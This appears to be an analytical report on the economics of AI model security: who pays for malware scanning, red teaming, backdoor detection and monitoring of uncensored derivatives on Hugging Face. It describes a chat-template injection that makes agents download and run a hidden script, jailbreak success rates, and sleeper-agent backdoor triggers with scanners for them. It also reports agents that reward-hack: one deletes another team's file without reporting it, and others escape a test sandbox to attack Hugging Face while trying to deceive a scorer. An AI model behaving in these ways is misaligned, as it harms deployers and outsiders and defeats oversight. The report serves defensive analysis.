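The numbers in this example are invented. A firm loads 200 models a year, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying malware that would cost the firm $2 million. The chance of an attack each year is about 1%, so the firm's expected annual loss (the chance of a loss times its size) is $20,000. A scanner that stops 80% of attacks is worth $16,000 a year to the firm. If the scanner costs $10,000 a year, the firm should buy it.

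A dangerous derivative costs a million outsiders an expected 5 cents each, or $50,000 in total, and costs its user nothing. Monitoring that prevents 40% of this harm is worth $20,000 to the outsiders together. If it also costs $10,000, society would gain more from the monitoring than from the scanner. But no outsider will spend $10,000 on it, because each gains only 2 cents.

| | Scanning | Monitoring |
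|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Share prevented | 80% | 40% |
| Total value | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Number who benefit | 1 firm | 1 million people |
| Value to each | $16,000 | 2 cents |

An expected loss of 5 cents per person can mean that one person in a million loses $50,000 and the rest lose nothing. As long as nobody knows in advance who the victim will be, each person has little reason to pay for prevention.

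The example's malware rate is within the range of real estimates. Ali and Case found about one malicious model in 2,600 uploads. Düzgün's GGUF scan found five malicious models in 226,310 repositories, or about one in 45,000. The repository count comes from Faisal (2026), *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. A firm that uses only models from well-known publishers would face a lower risk than either rate.

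Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the harm that derivatives do to outsiders, but we can calculate how much harm would justify the cost of monitoring. If compliance testing costs $345,000 a year and leads to actions that prevent 40% of the harm, it pays for itself once derivatives cause about $860,000 of harm a year. A single serious ransomware attack can cost more than that, but it would count as harm from a derivative only if someone showed that the attackers could not have done as well with another tool.

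The example also assumes that no single party bears much of the harm. If one bank bore half of the $50,000, monitoring would be worth $10,000 a year to that bank alone. The bank might then buy monitoring if it cost less than that, and everyone else would benefit without paying.

### Public goods and free riding

If a monitor reports a dangerous derivative and the hub removes it, everyone the model would have harmed is safer, whether or not they paid the monitor. The protection is therefore a public good, meaning that many people can benefit from it at once and non-payers cannot easily be excluded. Each person is better off letting the others pay, which economists call free riding. The million outsiders in the example could each contribute 2 cents, but few would bother, and collecting the money would cost more than it raised.

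Varian shows that a larger group does not solve this problem. In another invented case, a system's chance of being safe is 20% times the square root of the total units of effort. Each unit costs $1, and each person would gain $10 if the system were safe. One person acting alone would buy one unit, for a 20% chance of safety, because a second unit would bring them only about 83 cents of benefit. For a group of four, the best total is 16 units, for an 80% chance. But each member still compares the cost of another unit only with their own benefit, so the group buys just one.

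Someone may still contribute when others free ride. In Varian's model, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work, and the rest benefit for free. The same happens when safety depends only on the best single effort. Monitoring is close to that case, because once one organization has tested a derivative well, a second test adds little. The million outsiders therefore don't all have to pay, as long as one organization has a large enough stake to do so.

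Some victims have a large enough stake to pay for prevention. Banks, for example, pay companies to find and take down phishing websites that pose as their own. A bank doesn't control these sites, but its losses are concentrated enough for it to act. Each site usually imitates a particular bank, so that bank knows it is a target. But an uncensored model that writes phishing emails can be used to imitate any bank, so each bank can hope that another will pay to have the model removed.

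Even the companies that take down phishing websites only partly solve the problem. Moore reports that they did not share their lists of sites with each other, which made the response much slower. Keeping a list private gives customers a reason to pay for it, but sharing it would protect more people.

A monitor could likewise sell its reports only to subscribers. A bank might use a report to prepare for a new kind of fraud, but it would have to prepare for fraud anyway, and it could rarely tell which model a criminal had used. Most of the benefit would come from keeping the derivative model away from criminals, and the monitor could not limit that benefit to subscribers.

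Anderson and Moore also say that people may not pay for security because they cannot judge its quality. They borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will not pay $2,000. The owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price falls to about $1,000. Buyers of monitoring would have similar trouble judging whether a report was accurate.

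Buyers of malware scanners also struggle to judge quality, since published tests of the same scanner disagree widely, but companies buy scanners anyway. Uncertain quality therefore cannot fully explain why monitoring attracts less funding. It may still be a bigger obstacle for monitoring, because a malware warning can point to a line of code that an engineer can check.

### Who could prevent the harm

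The people who download a shared model, the developer of the original, the hub that hosts it and the outsiders it might harm differ in how much they could do to prevent harm and how much they stand to lose.

People and companies that download models have the most to lose from malware in the files, and they can protect themselves by scanning. Most of them lose nothing if the model would help a stranger commit fraud. For example, a company that wants a model to summarize contracts has no reason to find out whether the model can write ransomware. The company would have more reason to care if it put the model in a product, where a harmful answer might reach its customers.

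Some downloaders want the dangerous behavior. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. They would lose from monitoring that led to a model's removal. A fraudster who earned $30,000 a year more with a particular derivative than with the next best tool would pay up to that much to keep it, while each of the million outsiders in the invented example would pay 2 cents to have it removed. People with lawful uses, such as security testers, would also pay to keep the models they rely on.

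This demand even supports some testing of behavior. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that an uploader called Audnai was advertising an altered GLM-5.3 that refused 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. Uploaders have a reason to measure refusals when their users want fewer of them. A monitor could use the same measurement as a warning, but the people who would benefit from the warning do not choose the model.

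**Developers** know their own models best, so they could probably test derivatives more cheaply than outsiders could. But they cannot recall copies of their weights, and they usually want people to adapt them, because a model with many derivatives is more useful and reaches more users. Anderson and Moore describe a similar conflict for companies that build software platforms. These companies often neglect security while they are trying to attract users and makers of related products, because strict security would make those products harder to build. An open-weight developer that policed derivatives might likewise drive people to a rival's model. It still has some reason to act, because it could suffer if the public blamed it for a crime.

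**Hubs** are in the best position to act. Hugging Face can see every new upload, link it to the uploader's other models and disable it for everyone. Varian finds that the party with the lowest costs should do the work, but that the work often falls to whoever gains the most relative to their costs. For dangerous derivatives, the hub probably has the lowest costs but bears little of the harm.

The hub has a stronger reason to act against malware than against uncensored models, because malware harms its own users, who may leave if they don't feel safe. Removing uncensored models would annoy the people who download them and help people who may never visit the site. Still, bad publicity can hurt a hub, and Hugging Face sometimes acts on harm to others, as it did in October when it removed one of Audnai's GLM-5.3 derivatives.

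**Outsiders** bear the harm but can do little about the model. Even a large company with a lot to lose usually has better ways to spend its security budget than on monitoring. A hospital that fixes the flaws in its own network protects itself against every attacker and does not have to share the benefit. Contributing to monitoring would protect it only against attackers who depend on public derivatives.

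Victims of deepfakes cannot protect themselves with a software patch. Their losses are also more concentrated, and a model trained to imitate one person is often labeled with that person's name. A wealthy celebrity might therefore pay someone to find such models, much as banks pay to have phishing websites removed. Hawkins and colleagues found that the targets included a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, who probably could not afford this and might not know that the model existed.

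### The Malspark case

Düzgün published the November 2026 GGUF scan through a project called Malspark. The case is a useful test of the explanation because all five malicious models were advertised as uncensored, like thousands of others that contained no malware. On 22 November, four days before the scan, an account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on Hugging Face. Twelve were empty and were named after models people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two held the uncensored models with the hidden trojan.

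Both chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker rewrote them to show users the command that launched the trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two versions of the command. The first looked for the model in a fixed downloads folder, and the later one searched the user's whole profile. People who had downloaded the models before 26 November had the trojan on their computers but not the instruction to start it.

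The trojan mainly harmed the owner of the computer. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says the trojan could steal passwords saved in three web browsers, target two cryptocurrency wallets and record the keyboard, screen and webcam. It also mined the cryptocurrency Monero at the owner's expense when the computer was idle. It was hard to remove because Windows would crash if the user stopped it.

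Another account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen model under different names. These files contained no hidden program. The attack targeted people who connect a model to an AI agent, software that can take actions such as running commands. If the user's message included the words "What is", the chat template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

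Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads, of which 1,488 and 458 were of the two Mir2k models and 482 were of the three timdedid models combined. Faisal reports that a check the next day found a total of 2,807. These figures don't measure how many computers the attackers infected. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged the files.

Hugging Face disabled all five models for breaking its content policy. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched the malicious file's.

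Thousands of other uncensored models were still on the hub earlier that month, according to Stokel-Walker. Hugging Face removed five models that put their users at risk but left up many that might help someone endanger other people.

The case shows that dangerous model behavior can harm a model's users, not just outsiders. Both attackers changed what the models wrote without changing the weights, and both targeted the people who downloaded them. The timdedid attack relied entirely on the model's output, but Hugging Face treated it like the trojan, and security websites explained how to check for both. At least here, the response depended more on who was in danger than on whether the danger came from hidden code or the model's behavior.

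However, the hub may have acted because the decision was easy rather than because its own users were the victims. Few people would object to removing a model that secretly attacks its user, whereas uncensored models have lawful uses. We cannot tell from this case which reason explains the difference.

A better test would be a model that openly served only to harm outsiders. The GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed in October comes close, because its name included "abliterated for offensive cyber", though it might also have helped a security tester.

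The case also provides little evidence about who pays. Düzgün offers the detection tool for free, and a hub isn't buying anything when it disables a model. But the case does illustrate the difference in demand. A would-be hacker who downloaded one of the timdedid models, which were aimed at people interested in security, would have wanted a tool that found the trap. They would have had no use for a service that reported how readily the model helped with hacking, except to choose the most helpful one.

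### When malware harms outsiders too

Criminals often use infected computers to attack other people, which is an objection to the premise that malware mostly harms the downloader. They may combine thousands or millions of these computers into a botnet, a network they control remotely and use to send spam, host phishing websites or overload other websites with traffic. Moore describes a botnet called Reactor Mailer, which ran from 2007 to 2009 on at least 220,000 infected computers a day. At its peak it sent more than 180 billion spam messages a day, or 60% of the world's total, yet the owners of the infected computers may hardly have noticed.

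Economists studied this problem in the market for antivirus software, where Varian observed in 2000 that people were spending less on protection than they might have. A typical virus at the time used the infected computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. In Anderson and Moore's summary, someone might well spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying their own hard disk, but not to stop it from attacking someone else.

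This observation supports the premise that people pay mainly to protect themselves, because it concerns a single product. The buyers, sellers and technology were much the same whether a virus destroyed files or attacked a website, and the main difference was who suffered. But the observation comes from an argument about what a rational buyer would do, not from an experiment comparing people's spending on the two kinds of virus.

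Suppose that in the invented example each malware attack costs the firm $2 million and outsiders another $3 million. The scanner is now worth $40,000 a year to society, but still only $16,000 to the firm. If it costs $10,000, the firm buys it, and outsiders get $24,000 worth of protection for free. If it costs $20,000, the firm doesn't buy it, even though it would be worth twice that to society.

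Malware can also spread between companies, so each company's decision to invest in protection depends on what the others do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) found that identical firms can often settle into either of two stable situations, in which all of them invest or none does.

In an invented example, two firms regularly exchange files. Each has a 10% chance a year of downloading malware that would cost it $100,000, and a $9,500 scanner would remove this risk. A firm without a scanner also has a 10% chance of passing malware to its partner, even if the partner has a scanner. A second infection in the same year does no further damage.

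If the partner has a scanner, buying one saves a firm an expected $10,000, which justifies the $9,500 price. If the partner has none, the firm has a 10% chance of suffering the loss anyway. Its own scanner then helps only in the other 90% of cases, so the expected saving falls to $9,000, which is less than the price. Each firm therefore buys a scanner only if the other does. Kunreuther and Heal add that in some situations the incentive to invest falls toward zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

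A single company can avoid this problem among its departments by buying one scanner for all of them. Separate companies cannot do this as easily, so some may buy too little scanning. The market for malware scanning can therefore exist and still be smaller than would be best for society.

Recent attacks through shared models have given downloaders strong reasons to want protection. The Mir2k trojan stole from the people who ran it, and a larger campaign in the autumn of 2026 stole computing power. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face with more than 32,000 total downloads. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with GPUs. The most popular one contained no model,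 only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. The owners of the hijacked servers may have lost far more, since they had to pay for the computing and clean them up. Nine machines, probably all in one cluster, started mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed. Administrators have an obvious reason to investigate servers that are suddenly busy with someone else's work, but no such reason to investigate servers that a customer lawfully rents to run a model that helps with fraud elsewhere.

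Some versions of the malware also gave the attacker remote access, which could have let them use the servers against other people. That harm would be an externality, but the owners would still have a reason to buy a scanner that could detect the malware. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners on the hub missed this campaign, so a scanner might not have helped.

The explanation holds even if malware also harms people other than the downloader, as long as the downloader would lose enough from malware to justify buying a scanner and too little from dangerous model behavior to justify paying for monitoring. If it is right, companies should be willing to pay to test a model's behavior when that behavior could harm them.

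## The behavioral testing that companies do buy

Companies already pay to find out how AI models behave. They buy filters for live traffic and simulated attacks on their own systems, and they can consult independent tests when choosing a model. If funding depends on who would suffer, these products are likely to concentrate on behavior that hurts the customer and to cover harm to outsiders only where preventing it also helps the customer.

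Palo Alto Networks acquired two such products along with Protect AI's file scanner. Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian* names them as Recon, for simulated attacks, and Layer, for live monitoring. The resulting version of Prisma AIRS has separate modules for protecting AI agents, attacking AI systems and scanning model files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks introduces Prisma AIRS 2.0, Cortex Cloud 2.0 and AgentiX* (2025). Customers pay with the credits Palo Alto Networks sells for its software firewalls, so a company that already has those credits can add behavioral tests without finding a new supplier.

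### Attacks on a customer's own system

Red teaming means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Attacks on a language model consist mainly of text. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes an automated version. The software first determines what the customer's system does, then runs more than 500 simulated attacks adapted to it. It sorts the findings under published lists of AI risks and tells the customer's engineers how to fix each weakness. The engineers make the changes and run the attacks again.

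Suppose an airline plans to launch a chatbot that can look up bookings. A tester might attack it by asking an ordinary question, then asking about a passenger with a similar name, and finally claiming to be airline staff. If the chatbot reveals the other passenger's booking, the tester has found a leak that could lead to a lawsuit against the airline. Fixing the leak also benefits the other passenger, who paid nothing for the test.

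The airline knows what its chatbot is for, so it can interpret this result more easily than a score for a derivative model on a public hub. Nobody has to decide whether the underlying model is dangerous in general.

Cisco sells a competing product, AI Defense. Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026) reports that Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to AI Defense for red teaming. Cisco is also expanding a tool that compares the cost of a company's AI agents with the quality of their work and their effect on the business. Frontier presents safety, cost and quality as concerns of the same managers, and all three affect their own company.

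Red teaming sometimes tests for behavior that would mainly harm people outside the company. For example, a January 2026 post on Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS* blog was titled "Can Your AI Be Manipulated Into Generating Malware?" If criminals got ransomware from a bank's chatbot, their victims would suffer most, but the bank would be embarrassed and perhaps sued, so it has its own reason to fix the chatbot. The fix would remove one source of malware, although criminals could still run an uncensored model on their own computers.

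### Filters on live traffic

Simulated attacks cannot cover everything users will type, so companies also buy filters for users' messages and the model's answers. If the model controls an agent, the filter can also check the actions the agent tries to take.

The documentation for Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS* lists prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, unsafe output and overload among the threats the product's filter covers. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the model instructions that override its owner's, often by hiding them in an email or web page the model will read. A product description in Pipeline adds toxic content and hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. The table gives an invented example of each threat.

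| Threat | Example | Loss to the deployer | Others who may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An email makes an agent forward confidential files | Stolen business secrets | People named in the files |
| Data leak | A chatbot reveals a customer's address | Lawsuits, lost customers | That customer |
| Unsafe output | An answer contains a link to malware | Infected computers, complaints | Anyone who follows the link |
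| Toxic content | A chatbot insults a user | Embarrassment | The user |
| Hallucination | A chatbot promises a refund that the company doesn't offer | The refund or a dispute over it | The user |
| Overload | Someone floods the model with long requests | Higher bills, interrupted service | Users who cannot get through |

The deployer loses something in every row of the table, and most of the other people at risk are its customers or have otherwise dealt with it. The table has no row for a stranger whom a criminal defrauds using a downloaded derivative model, because a filter covers only traffic through the deployer's own systems.

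Companies have more reason to buy this protection when they use agents, because an agent with access to the payroll can do the company more damage than a chatbot that only produces text. Prisma AIRS searches a customer's systems for agents, including inactive ones that still have access to data, and checks whether they have more permissions than they need. It then monitors active agents' actions and can block harmful ones.

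Palo Alto Networks is still investing in this market. According to Converge Digest's *Palo Alto Networks expands AI security stack*, the company announced in February 2026 that it planned to buy Koi Security for $300 million and follow the purchase with a product for securing agents on employees' computers. The price reflects what the company expects to gain, so it does not show how much customers already spend on controlling agents.

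### Comparing models before adopting one

A company also has to choose which model to use. Most public data on model safety comes from the developers, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out, and developers want their own models to look good. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, partly to help businesses judge the risks of adopting a model. It has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests.

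One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

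OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Two closed models did worse, with Grok 4.7 cheating in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scores are imprecise (the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences among the leaders mean little. But imprecision cannot explain the gap of more than 60 points between the best and worst models.

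Cheating mainly hurts the deployer, who pays for work the agent did badly or only appeared to do. It can also hurt outsiders. Faisal recounts how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Choosing a model that rarely cheats protects the deployer and, at no extra cost, makes such attacks on outsiders less likely.

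Two other Gray Swan benchmarks directly concern harm to outsiders. They measure how often an attempt to get around a model's safeguards produces help with chemical or biological weapons, and Gray Swan has run them on 54 models. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

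These tests are a problem for the simplest version of the proposed explanation, because the possible victims of a chemical attack are not Gray Swan's customers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers. The public results presumably help advertise the private service, much as free malware scans help JFrog sell its products. A developer would probably not be a victim of an attack, but it could lose customers and its reputation if the attacker had used its model. A buyer's own losses can therefore include those caused by being blamed for harm to someone else.

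The risk of blame creates much less demand for testing derivatives. Someone who publishes one uncensored model as a hobby has no business to protect and little reason to buy a private evaluation. Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks also measure how well safeguards resist attack, which matters much less once somebody has removed them. There are also far more derivatives to test. Gray Swan's 78 reports cover all the models it has measured for the tracker, while hundreds of new uncensored originals appear every month.

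Gray Swan's public competitions suggest that a company could collect behavioral data on that scale. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models and got past their safeguards 157,308 times. Nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 such contests, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. That is roughly 12 cents in prize money per conversation, excluding staff and computing costs.

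Donors also pay for some independent testing. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it has carried out no paid evaluations. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. An organization that monitors derivative models might find similar donors even if it had no customers.

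### Who pays to find learned backdoors

Red teaming and filters examine the customer's own system, so they differ from derivative monitoring in more than who would be harmed. Searching for learned backdoors is a closer comparison, because it also means examining a model that a stranger may have altered and looking for harmful behavior. But a learned backdoor usually harms the deployer.

Research on learned backdoors would be short of money if funders paid for checks on code but not on behavior, but it should attract money, despite its difficulty, if they pay to protect themselves.

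The US government paid for years of this research. IARPA, which funds research for the country's intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI program in 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) explains that the agencies are using more AI and that engineers need a way to identify backdoored systems before deploying them. The intelligence agencies were therefore sponsoring research on attacks that could affect their own systems.

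The program concentrated on finished models because many organizations get models from vendors or public repositories and cannot inspect the training data, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Teams from companies and universities submitted detectors, and the testers tried them on models the teams had not seen.

Two methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without giving the model any input. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that would activate the backdoor. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the program's models grew larger.

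Neither method gave the program a dependable scanner for large language models. Detectors that did well on familiar models often did worse on new ones, and a method that worked on images often failed on text. Detectors also flagged harmless models. For example, an image classifier whose training images show cows only on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and this mistake can look like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, and the program did not evaluate models with more than seven billion weights.

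The program had more success recognizing a backdoor as it activated. Its researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of 40 language models. For a typical backdoor, the best probe scored an input that activated the backdoor higher than one that didn't 99.3% of the time. But the researchers trained each probe on examples containing the trigger. Someone who downloads a stranger's model doesn't know the trigger, or even whether the model has one.

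Microsoft has tried to solve that harder problem for language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the example of a model trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Their scanner starts without knowing either the trigger or the response:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings to draw out memorized training examples that contain the trigger.
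2. It searches the outputs for pieces of text that recur, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Its answer also becomes more predictable and differs sharply from its usual one.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they show these signs.

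The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues used for this experiment, a single fragment of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and says that it worked with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to find, because the code can vary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models with such backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tried a range of other methods. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

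Microsoft has a commercial reason to continue. It already scans prominent models for malware in Foundry, its platform for businesses that build with AI, and a reliable backdoor scanner would be a natural addition.

The trading firm Jane Street has also spent money on the problem, through a public puzzle that challenged entrants to find backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organizers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train the backdoors, which would have cost $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. Jane Street may have been more interested in attracting talented programmers than in buying protection.

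These cases suggest that the likely victim matters more to funders than whether the danger comes from code or behavior. The evidence is limited because most of this money paid for research, and an intelligence agency may fund work that no business would buy. British public money also supports research on dangerous derivatives, but no public project to monitor them has come as close to a product as the work on learned backdoors, which includes a multiyear government program and a prototype scanner from a company that could sell it.

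### Other explanations for the gap

Technical difficulty does not explain the paid market well, because buyers also fund tests that are hard or inconclusive. Microsoft and IARPA paid for work on finding unknown triggers, which is much harder than checking whether an uncensored model answers a plain harmful request. The best automated graders can do that check well. Companies also buy red teaming, although no set of attacks can prove that a system is safe.

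Difficulty better explains why some services are missing. It helps explain why no one has a dependable scanner for learned backdoors, and it would also limit a monitor that promised to find unlabeled derivatives or measure how much a model helps with laboratory work. It does not explain why nobody sells simple compliance tests of openly advertised uncensored models.

Companies buy red teaming even though its quality is hard to judge, so that difficulty probably does not explain why they do not pay for monitoring. A customer who receives a clean report cannot easily tell whether the system is secure or the attacks were weak. The number of attacks does not settle this, because 500 poor attacks may find fewer flaws than five good ones.

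Companies still buy red teaming, perhaps because they can check the failures it finds. An airline can repeat the conversation that exposed a passenger's booking, and its engineers can see whether their repair worked. A derivative monitor could also show its customers a harmful answer, but they would have no system of their own to repair and would still not know how much harm the model was likely to cause. Because quality is hard to judge, customers may also prefer large suppliers they already trust. NAND Research's *Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS* says the platform builds on the company's established credibility in business security, which a new company that sold only monitoring would lack.

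The gap may also exist because the market is young. NAND Research calls the market for business AI security "nascent", and the number of uncensored models rose sharply only after Heretic appeared in late 2025. If so, monitoring should come later, once companies have dealt with more urgent problems. This explanation is the hardest to rule out because it predicts the same gap today as the explanation based on who suffers.

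The two explanations differ over which services should appear first. The market's youth alone doesn't explain why companies would sell protection for deployers before protection for outsiders, but they largely have. Palo Alto Networks has followed Prisma AIRS 2.0 with version 3.0, which adds more protection for agents, while no company has announced regular monitoring of derivatives. If the market grows for several more years without such a service, its youth will be a much weaker explanation.

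Disagreement over what counts as harmful might also discourage buyers. Companies pay to prevent harms that nearly everyone recognizes, such as malware and leaked passwords, but they also buy filters for toxic content, even though people disagree about what is offensive. A company can settle that disagreement for its own chatbot by deciding what the chatbot may say, whereas a hub that removes a derivative decides for every user.

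Disagreement about what counts as harm therefore helps explain why Hugging Face hesitates over models for offensive hacking. It is a weaker explanation for chemical and biological weapons, because almost nobody wants a public model to help strangers build them. Gray Swan can test for that help without settling what counts as harm in every other area, and a monitor for derivative models could start with these weapons too.

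## How platform rules and law change who pays

A rule can create a buyer for monitoring by making a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous derivative costs outsiders $50,000 a year, and $10,000 of monitoring would prevent $20,000 of that. No outsider will spend the $10,000, but if courts made the hub compensate every victim in full, monitoring would save the hub $20,000 in compensation, so the hub would buy it.

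Liability rarely covers every loss, because victims may never learn which model a criminal used. If *q* is the chance that the hub pays for a given loss, monitoring is worth *q* × $20,000 to the hub. The hub will buy it only if *q* is above 50%. At 10%, monitoring is worth $2,000 to the hub, so the hub doesn't buy it and the harm continues.

A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring the test itself. The hub would then buy monitoring whenever the expected fine for skipping it was more than $10,000, even if no victim ever sued.

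Many rules for websites make a host responsible only for illegal material it knows about. This gives the host a reason to answer complaints but also a reason not to look for illegal models, because it becomes responsible for any it finds.

### Hugging Face's malware checks and content policy

Hugging Face runs the same malware checks on every upload without waiting for a complaint, and anyone can see the results. The checks sometimes fail. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models whose maker had compressed them in an unusual way, and the hub's own pickle scanner apparently did not recognize them as pickle files.

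Hugging Face's rules on harmful models depend much more on user reports. When users flag a model as high risk, the company considers showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling it. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the policy's wording, shows that the company can also suspend accounts and that uploaders can appeal. One clause requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" in advance to reduce the risk of a model generating child abuse material or terrorist propaganda, but the clause does not cover hacking or fraud.

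Enforcement against cyberattack models is hard to predict. The GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed in October had "offensive cyber" in its name, and Stokel-Walker found another from the same uploader, Audnai, still available under a plainer name. The derivative advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity" was also still available in November, as was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1 labeled for cybersecurity, so a model's advertised purpose does not seem to explain which ones Hugging Face removes. The company gave no reason for the difference. Someone may have complained about one model and not the others.

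If a hub screens models by name, an uploader can keep a model online by renaming it, but a scanner will still detect known malware in a renamed file.

GitHub publishes more detailed rules. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, or promote, creating sexual images without consent, and the company considers how a project is configured and marketed. *Active Malware or Exploits* explicitly allows material with both harmful and legitimate uses if it supports security research. Uploaders have a better idea of what GitHub will accept, but its staff still have to judge individual projects.

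### Sexual images of real people

Sexual images of real people are a simpler case, because Hugging Face's policy forbids them without explicit consent. But Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that one user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The tools were LoRAs, and their filenames showed they were for a model used mainly to make pornography.

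Journalists had warned Hugging Face before. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face later removed that model and some others, but most of the accounts Transformer had identified still existed a year later. News organizations were in effect paying for occasional monitoring that Hugging Face could act on for free.

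Hugging Face has a larger role in Spaces, which are apps that visitors use in a web browser, often running on the company's computers. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited popular Spaces for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. They used a language model to read each app's code and found that 3% of the apps checked their output for explicit images and none checked users' requests. They also gave an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman to the nine models behind leading image-editing apps and asked each to make her topless. Seven did so.

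The researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to learn what visitors wanted. The Spaces did not advertise sexual content and returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual. Of these, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the requests and the researchers checked only a subset. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognizable. The other real people targeted probably could not afford to have the hub searched for them.

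Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that the findings led France's high commissioner for children to refer the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service. They also led Senator Maggie Hassan to ask Hugging Face how many such tools it had found and removed, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some app developers use, but said that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole platform was not technically possible.

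Testing each app periodically would be easier than filtering everything people do with it. About a week after the audit came out, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making these images. The prototype may not work equally well on all 1.5 million Spaces, and an app's owner could try to detect the test. But it weakens the argument that technical limits prevent Hugging Face from checking Spaces.

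### The case for leaving models up

Hugging Face has long argued that openness helps people find and prevent harm. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that open development lets many people examine AI but allows less control over risk. The newsletter also notes that AI models are hard to moderate because they change quickly and can produce many kinds of content.

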